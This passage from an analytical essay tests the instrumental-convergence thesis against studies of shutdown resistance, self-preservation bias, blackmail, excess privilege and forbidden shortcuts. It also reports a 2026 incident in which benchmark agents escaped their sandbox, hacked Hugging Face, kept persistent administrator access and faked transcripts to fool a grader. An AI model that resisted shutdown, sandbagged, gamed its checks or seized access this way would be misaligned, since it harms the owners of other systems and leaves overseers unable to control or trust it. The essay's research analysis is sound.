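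Bostrom's wording invites this complaint. "A wide range" of goals might mean half of them or nearly all of them, so a defender can fit the thesis both to an agent that grabs resources and to one that doesn't. Experimenters also disagree about what they are measuring. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) also counts forbidden shortcuts that are the only way to finish the task. An agent that takes another team's budget because nothing else will keep a service running clearly counts under *Instrumental Choices*, but arguably not under *SysAdmin*.

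The means-end explanation can still be tested. If we know a model's task, we can change how much a resource would help with it and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. A model that took the resource just as often when it was useless would count against the explanation. But these experiments cover only the goals that experimenters set, so they can't measure the share of all possible goals that make power worth seeking. Arepo's objection is strongest against claims about that share, which the experiments can't settle.

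### Models that avoid being switched off

In the best-known shutdown test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

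The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and to 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

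Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model didn't allow the shutdown, it usually wrote that it had to finish the maths problems, or at least keep its answers, because the user had also asked for those. The researchers rewrote the instructions to say that shutdown took priority over the problems, and that the model should keep asking for the next problem when shutdown was due. It then complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 after they told it that the shutdown would wipe it and a newer model would replace it. With the new instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown.

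In the simplest and most informative control, the researchers ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models obeyed every time. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after finishing as before, so this is good evidence against a general survival motive in those models, at least in that setting. Researchers on both sides now attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to finish the task.

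The choice between calling this unclear instructions and calling it instrumental convergence is partly a matter of labels. Russell's coffee-fetching robot also has a reason to stay on only until it has delivered the coffee, and it needs no fear of death to have that reason. But the labels suggest different expectations. A better instruction removes confusion, whereas a model that had reasoned from its task to the value of staying on might do the same in a situation the new instruction didn't cover. Ambiguity is also a hard explanation to accept for Grok 4's 67 per cent, since the instructions had said what to do if the shutdown interfered with the task.

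Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from these tests. The models had nothing harmful to do, there was only one task, and most of the resistance that remained after the warnings came from a single model. He suggests that the results for the other twelve could be evidence against widespread resistance. The runs with clear instructions support that reading better than the original runs, in which three models from two companies nearly always stayed on. The original runs still matter because people who deploy agents will not always think to mention shutdown.

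### Making way for a successor

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that tested models in a fictional company. In the best-known version, Claude 4 could work out from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper about agents that cover up crimes, describes a more extreme scenario from the same research, in which an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature and the agent often failed to report the emergency.

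In one version, the model had no particular goal to protect, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models resorted to blackmail anyway. This result is the hardest to explain, because means-end reasoning should have favoured accepting a replacement that would pursue the same ends more effectively. Bostrom similarly thinks that software may have less reason to preserve any one copy than to preserve its goals.

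Some models expressed distrust of the emails' claims about the successor, and such distrust would make their behaviour instrumentally reasonable. Others simply asserted that survival was critical, or made up a rule that allowed them to protect themselves. The Anthropic team suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Imitation of fiction seems at least as likely, because the scenario's affair, deadline and impending shutdown resemble the plot of a thriller. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that a test resembling role-play can't easily separate a model's own tendencies from role-playing.

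Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used a less dramatic test in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each comparing the test scores of a deployed AI system with those of a candidate replacement that was up to five percentage points better on average. Every model judged each scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the deployed system when playing that role, but recommended the upgrade when playing the candidate.

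Of 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at 3.5 per cent, and a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first had the highest at 77.7 per cent. Random answers can't explain the high rates. A model that answered at random in each role would favour itself both times in 25 per cent of scenarios and vote against itself both times in another 25 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues found the second pattern extremely rare.

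A model might still be arguing for whichever role it was given, without caring about survival. Migliarini and colleagues checked this by asking each model to judge the same scenarios as an outsider. The verdicts it gave as the candidate generally matched the outsider's, while in the models with the highest rates, the verdicts it gave as the deployed system often didn't. A model that simply argued for its role would have exaggerated in both. But the bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two points better, and at such small gaps the outsider often preferred to keep the existing system too. In those cases, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, departed from the outsider's view as the candidate rather than as the deployed system.

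Changing the wording had a large effect on the two versions of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open model, one of which reasons at length before it answers:

| Added to the instructions | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
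| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's ordinary rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so only the last of its changes stands out clearly. The version without reasoning still favoured itself in nearly a third of scenarios after an explicit instruction to accept replacement, which ambiguity can't easily explain. Means-end reasoning doesn't explain it well either, because longer reasoning should make a model better at finding means to its ends, but here it lowered the rate.

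A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used published scores of real models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger, including some with worse scores. In all these cases, though, the models only gave opinions about an upgrade and didn't have to act to prevent one.

### More access than the task needs

A stricter test of whether models seek resources is to make available resources that they don't need for their task. Azarm and colleagues did this by putting seven leading models in charge of a Linux computer in an isolated environment. One task was to create an account that let an auditor read the system's logs but change nothing. An agent that also gave itself full administrator rights during this task would count as seeking power. Each run had ten tasks in a row, and the agent could see the whole list from the start,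 so extra access might have been useful later. In some conditions, the instructions also warned that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests.

Across 2,800 tasks, Azarm and colleagues estimated that each model sought power between zero and about 5 per cent of the time. The judges were other language models, which at first flagged too much, so the researchers corrected the estimates using human labels. As a check, they explicitly prompted a model to seek power, and the judges caught it every time. This shows the judges could recognise blatant power-seeking, but it is weaker evidence that they could recognise subtle cases.

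These low rates are evidence against the idea that current models value control for its own sake, since control was available throughout. They are weaker evidence about whether models seek control as a means to other goals, because an agent that could do the auditor's task in one command had little to gain from administrator rights. Gallow would not expect such an agent to seek them.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used a looser criterion and found much higher rates. In each of 544 scenarios, an agent had three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, and any one of the six was enough for the task. To look up a meeting, for example, an agent could read the calendar or open the user's entire workspace, including emails and files. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as excessive if the agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow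 ones. Six of eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B the highest at 64.9 per cent. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

The agents became less restrained when their tools failed. Yang and colleagues made the narrow tools fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after a single failure in 13 more scenarios and after two failures in another 35. This is roughly what means-end reasoning predicts if the agent takes each failure as a sign that narrow tools won't work. That conclusion would be mistaken, but the agent would still be choosing tools based on what it believed the task needed.

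The models' choices also depended on what the broad tools offered. Most models were least likely to choose tools that reached more people or systems than necessary, and more often chose tools that gave them an administrator's authority or skipped a safety check. Llama-3.1-8B did the latter in over 70 per cent of the relevant scenarios, compared with 28 per cent for wider reach. Agents seeking control in general would presumably seek reach as well, so these agents seem more inclined to remove obstacles. However, the most common kind of excess for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet was access that lasted longer than the task required (16.5 and 6.6 per cent, respectively), which is closer to what people usually mean by control.

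*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of excessive access, identifies a more ordinary cause. A model asked to deal with several targets may assume that it needs a tool that reaches all of them at once, when it could use a narrow tool on each in turn. This excessive access still makes a mistake or a break-in more damaging, but we can't infer from it that the model wanted more power.

### When the honest route is blocked

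Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied how badly an agent needed a shortcut in seven tasks that resemble ordinary office work. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, a cost-control system is about to end the training of a machine-learning model. The agent can either save the work and request more time, or interfere with the system.

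Each task had eight versions, which differed in whether the instructions forbade the shortcut clearly, vaguely or not at all, whether the agent thought somebody was watching, how high the stakes were, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official route worked. Ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent).

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern fits means-end reasoning. It also fits the calculation for an agent deciding whether to take over extra machines, in which the risk worth taking rises steeply as the chance of success without them falls. Valuing control for itself doesn't explain the pattern,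 because the resources were there whether or not the official route worked. Imitation doesn't explain it well either, since raising the stakes should have made the scene more like a story and so had a larger effect.

Learned rule-breaking fits the results just as well, though, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to identify the cause. Their figures also include shortcuts that have little to do with control. For example, an agent that moves funds so that an audit passes may only want to complete the audit.

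The differences between models are harder to explain with a general thesis. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of all cases. They took the shortcut in roughly 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models. All ten had the same tasks and the same reasons to use the shortcut. They presumably differed in how much weight they gave the rules, how well they understood them, or how readily they came up with the shortcut. Carlsmith and Thorstad say we need to know these things before we can infer what an agent will do from what would help it.

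Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that earlier research by Hopman and colleagues also found low rates of scheming in realistic scenarios, but that a short passage encouraging the model to act as an independent agent could change those rates considerably. PropensityBench, which puts models under operational pressure and offers them simulated dangerous tools, found that they often chose the high-risk ones. These studies count different behaviours, so we can't compare their rates directly, but in all of them the same model can look harmless or reckless depending on the situation.

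### Instrumental goals over the course of training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, so many people expect instrumental goals to appear during this stage of training. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue such goals. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and pretending to be aligned. Another language model judges the answers, so the benchmark measures what a model writes rather than what it would do with real tools.

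Comparing two finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models usually differ in other ways too. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, therefore followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 saved stages of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic checks of its solutions.

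The share of instrumental answers was 25 per cent after training on the examples and 38 per cent after training on the pairs. It rose to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12 per cent by the end. Between training on the examples and the finished model, 13 of the 76 answers stopped being instrumental and 3 became so. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36 to 22 per cent over the same period.

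More than half of the initial rise therefore came before reinforcement learning started. The peak may be partly due to chance, because the stages on either side of it scored 34 and 38 per cent. The judging was also least reliable at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge every answer, and it agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of them at the peak, little better than chance, compared with 88 per cent at the end. The cap on answer length may also have affected the results. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer, and an answer cut off before its conclusion might look more harmless than the full answer would have.

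Even with these doubts, the result counts against the view that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental goals, though some kinds could still have this effect. A program that checks solutions to maths problems gives a model no reward for gaining money or access, whereas a company that trains an agent to run a business might reward this unintentionally. Taylor's explanation and learned rule-breaking both depend on such details. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common, which could help distinguish between them.

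### Cheating is not the same as seeking control

An agent that cheats on its task doesn't necessarily seek control. A student who copies an answer gets a better mark but no more power over the school. An agent can also gain power without breaking any rule, for example by asking for a larger budget and getting it. Azarm and colleagues looked for both behaviours in the same study, and their models were more prone to gaming the tests than to seeking power.

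Their models were also more prone to resist changes to their goals, a behavior that Azarm and colleagues classify separately from power-seeking. Bostrom would group the two together, because his list of convergent means includes both keeping one's goals and acquiring resources. A model can therefore fit his thesis without taking any resources.

*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a recent case of this kind, in which Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. In another, GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. GLM-5.3, on the other hand, wrote that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown. N8 Programs thinks that such models don't look like typical malicious schemers. This may be true, but the thesis still applies to models with good intentions. If an agent wants people to do well and expects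 training to make it care less about them, it has an instrumental reason to interfere with the training.

### When a model suspects a test

Language models sometimes detect that they are in an experiment, and this can distort the results in either direction. In 33 per cent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply at once in the DeepMind shutdown test, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the smaller number of cases where it failed to comply despite an advance warning, the figure was 89 per cent. A model that treats the test as a puzzle may look for a way to stay on as the solution, which could make it seem more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

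A model might also seem safer when it suspects it is being tested. Migliarini and colleagues told both versions of Qwen3-30B that they were taking part in an evaluation. The reasoning version's rate fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, while the other version's rose slightly, from 76.6 to 78.7 per cent. The fall is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so it is weak evidence. Even a reliable fall would be ambiguous, because the model might be hiding a preference for its own survival or might just compare the scores more carefully when it thinks it is being evaluated.

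Researchers try to keep agents from noticing that they are being tested by making tests look like everyday work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept the stakes low and left out obvious threats of replacement. Azarm and colleagues modelled their environment on real computer systems. They also searched the written reasoning for signs that the agents had noticed the test, although this search misses any suspicions that an agent doesn't write down.

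The need for realism also limits how much power a test can offer. An agent that ignores a spare password during routine maintenance has passed up something of little use to it, so we can't infer that it would also pass up control of a data centre. To find out, researchers would have to make a large amount of power seem easy to take, and a capable model might suspect that such an offer was a test.

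## What AI agents did after leaving their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents came within reach of considerable real power that no researcher had meant to give them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. From 8 July, some of them escaped the test environment by exploiting weaknesses in a service that supplied them with software packages. Within days they had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

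Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report traces which systems the agents entered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, focuses on how the agents reasoned and worked together. For this report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having other AI agents read them.

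OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks that they couldn't do. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

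$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Means-end reasoning predicts a difference like this, because agents that expect to fail have the most to gain by leaving. But working time may explain part of the difference. Agents presumably spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

### Why having the answers did not stop them

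OpenAI (2026) first reported in July that the agents had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. According to the August reports, however, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks within hours of setting up the board, so they already had the answers when they attacked Hugging Face.

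The agents carried on because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, even if it had the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. The work they did once they had the flag did not improve their scores.

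This makes the incident a poor test of whether agents stop once they have what they wanted, because these agents didn't think they had it. It does show that forecasters need to know what an agent believes as well as what it wants. Someone who knew how OpenAI's grader worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have expected them to stop on 9 July. An agent that wants to satisfy a grader it can't see may also never be sure it has done enough.

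### What they took

The agents gained access to a wide range of systems, and in most cases the reports indicate what they wanted it for.

| What the agents gained | What they used it for, or hoped to |
|---|---|
| Other people's accounts on outside services, and a cloud sandbox that another customer was renting | Searching for old solutions, reaching the internet, relaying traffic and storing files |
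| Hugging Face users' credentials, which were already exposed online | Getting into private datasets and starting the attack |
| The ability to run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, and administrator-level access to a cluster of machines | Finding the grader's code, other agents' transcripts or a way to change the test |
| Hugging Face's own credentials for its private network, databases, cloud services and messaging platform | Downloading source code and private data, though the reports give no purpose for some of the credentials |
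| Administrator rights over OpenAI's package service and, by 19 July, over one of its research clusters | In part, trying to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version |

Most of this served the task as the agents understood it. An AI labelled the motives of 100 agents for Wijk and colleagues, who had no time to check the labels carefully. By its labels, nearly all the agents were interested in the grader, 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. The AI also picked one main motive for each agent, which was understanding or reaching the grader for about 60 and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30. An interest in access for general purposes was common, but it was the main motive for at most about one agent in ten.

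Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something useful there. An agent that doesn't know what it will need has good reason to collect things that are useful for many purposes. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might help the group. One noted that it had "diverged" from its original challenge into work for what it called the swarm.

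Some evidence also suggests that agents stopped pursuing access when it turned out to be useless. One of the main coordinators sent agents to check whether the software they had to attack might be running on Hugging Face's machines. They found no connection, and the coordinator seemed to drop the idea, though its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Wijk and colleagues think the wider attack faded partly because many runs had ended and partly because it had produced nothing that helped trick a grader.

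Neither report describes agents trying to make money or using the captured servers to run more AI models. In its early *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. One agent noticed that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do so because of the ethical risk, but it continued the intrusion. One might expect an agent that wanted control for its own sake to have done more with this much access. But most of these agents had only a few days, and a plan to make money wouldn't have helped them pass their tests.

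### Whether they tried to last

The agents tried to keep control of some of the systems they had entered. In late June, agents in an earlier run of the same benchmark gave themselves two administrator accounts on OpenAI's package service. In July, agents obtained access tokens valid for a year and set up a program that let them keep sending commands to the Hugging Face servers. When OpenAI cleaned up on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created.

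Some of this access lasted after the agents that had obtained it stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights with less work than the earlier agents had needed. Control can therefore build up over many short runs even if no agent plans to keep it beyond its own task.

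The agents were much less protective of their own runs. Many volunteered for experiments that could crash their machines or make them fail, so that the others could learn about the grader. The others pressed one agent with a very large budget left to end its run early for the sake of the group. It first reasoned that this might throw away its own chances, then that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero", and agreed. The agent that started the board gave its notes to another agent that had the same task and more time. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that software may place less value on the survival of one copy than on its goals.

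Some agents judged that they had little to lose by making these sacrifices. One that had seen the flag in its own transcript called itself "poisoned" and predicted that the grader would fail it whatever it did. Agents that still judged that they could pass were sometimes more careful. One had prepared a script to tamper with the scoring process when it submitted its answer. It estimated that this would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20 per cent, so it removed the script minutes before submitting. Researchers rarely see an agent make this kind of calculation outside a test of its decision-making.

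There is little evidence about how the agents respond to shutdown. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Nothing suggests that the agents expected this, so we can't tell whether they would have resisted. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, some waited for what they took to be a temporary fault, and one told the others that a credential no longer worked. Others went back to attacking OpenAI's package service.

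The investigators ran twelve searches across all their transcripts, but none were for agents that copied themselves elsewhere or tried to avoid shutdown. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention either behaviour. The investigators also sorted the agents' messages by topic, which would probably have revealed a large organised effort to avoid shutdown but could easily have missed a few scattered attempts.

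The agents hid things mostly from machines. They worked out how to fake parts of their transcripts to fool the grader. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained fakes, all of which were small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents also often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but very rarely about how to avoid being noticed by people. Being hunted can give an escaped agent a reason to take over more machines, but these agents don't seem to have thought anyone was hunting them.

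### What their training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind its research model and found that it had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had far more control over the machine than anyone intended, made itself an administrator and changed the time. The reward it received made such behaviour more likely.

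As one of these training runs progressed, agents more often probed systems they had no permission to access, and more often shared data with each other through channels OpenAI hadn't provided. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate using an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to improvising their own tools. It says only that this training may have contributed to the incident, and the rising trend doesn't support a stronger claim.

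OpenAI had also reduced the test's safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking. The agents didn't have the instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial products, and no second model was reviewing their riskier actions. The system that monitors models' written reasoning wasn't covering these tests either. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

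After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, the rate of such attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100. The tasks presumably remained just as hard, so breaking out would still have been useful. If the result is reliable, it supports Thorstad and Gallow's point that what would help an agent poorly predicts what it will do.

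But unclear instructions can't explain much of what happened in July. The agents' instructions said to use only the intended flaw, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed the message as authorisation and resumed.

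A few agents refused to take part. Others took part but still objected to some actions. One agent that was using a hacked sandbox considered politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. When it asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), but the agents kept breaking into the servers. This resembles Carlsmith's worry about single prohibitions.

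### Whether the agents had gone rogue

Several commentators objected to calling these agents rogue. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* still accepts that the models acted with considerable autonomy and that OpenAI's security failed to contain them. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* cites a commentator called prinz, who considers the models "means-misaligned", because they pursued their assigned goal by forbidden routes, but not "ends-misaligned", because they had no other goal. The same post reports researcher Herbie Bradley's view that a case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by unintended means, doesn't imply instrumental convergence.

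Bradley is right that the incident doesn't establish the more alarming items on Bostrom's list, since nobody has reported that these agents resisted correction or copied themselves to safety. But the instrumental convergence thesis has always been about means, so it doesn't count against the thesis that the agents wanted nothing beyond the task. They took servers, credentials and lasting administrator rights because they thought these might help them pass a test, which is roughly what Omohundro said a chess robot would do. The distinction between means and ends helps in working out what went wrong in training, but it doesn't change the effect on Hugging Face.

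The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic, and that its technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. The causes OpenAI lists, such as broken tasks and rewards for shortcuts, are fairly prosaic. But they led several hundred agents to divide up the work of a serious intrusion, and they exist wherever companies train agents on large numbers of imperfect tasks.

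It is harder to say whether the agents were reasoning from ends to means or following a habit learned in training. They estimated risks and dropped unproductive lines of attack, which looks like reasoning. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined in, many without working out whether it would help them, which looks more like habit or following the crowd. The two explanations may also be less opposed than they seem. Rewarding a model for getting whatever access solves the problem could teach it either a list of tricks or the general lesson that access is useful, and the records from July fit both.

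Instrumental convergence is about agents with different goals, so the number of agents involved doesn't make this strong evidence for it. These agents had different tasks, but nearly all were copies of one model and wanted to pass what they took to be the same grader, so it isn't surprising that they wanted the same things. The earlier training runs are more relevant. One agent needed to fill in a spreadsheet from links it couldn't open, another needed a missing protein database, and a third had to change the time on a post. Each tried to get something from systems that OpenAI hadn't meant it to use that way. This is a small example of different goals leading to similar means, though all the agents had the same developer and OpenAI found these cases by looking for misbehaviour.

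Arepo's complaint that the thesis is too loose to predict anything is partly justified here. If the agents had submitted their flags on 9 July and stopped, a defender of the thesis could have said that they had no further use for resources. The thesis explained what the agents took better than it predicted whether they would take it. Predicting that would have required knowing about the impossible tasks, the imaginary grader and the rewards in training.

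### The cases nobody hears about

OpenAI isn't the only company with such a case. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. It is therefore no longer plausible that the July incident was peculiar to one company's software. But to test the escape claim, we would need to know what those agents did once they were outside, not just how many break-ins there were.

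We also hear about incidents because somebody noticed them, and agents that take a lot are easier to notice. Suppose 1,000 agents leave their environments and 100 of them go on to seize resources. If companies detect 80 per cent of those 100 but only 5 per cent of the 900 that do nothing much, they will find 80 of the first kind and 45 of the second. The share of known cases that involve seizing resources is then

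$$\frac{80}{80+45} = 64\%$$

although the true share is 10 per cent. The July case came to light in much this way. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, and OpenAI's security tools noticed unusual activity on its own systems. An agent that slipped out, looked up one fact and went back to work might have left nothing that anyone would investigate.

The records could also understate how often agents took resources, because an agent that hid what it took well enough would not appear in them. OpenAI discovered the extent of its agents' activity in May and June only when it went back to look. The investigators read the transcripts mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they can't rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how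 the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

One well-documented incident is enough to show that agents outside their constraints can seek control over resources. Measuring how often they do so would require a record of every agent that got out, including those that did nothing of interest. OpenAI has since searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour, so it may be able to compile such a record. So far it has published how often agents probed their surroundings and talked to each other without permission, but not what share of the agents that got out took more than they needed.
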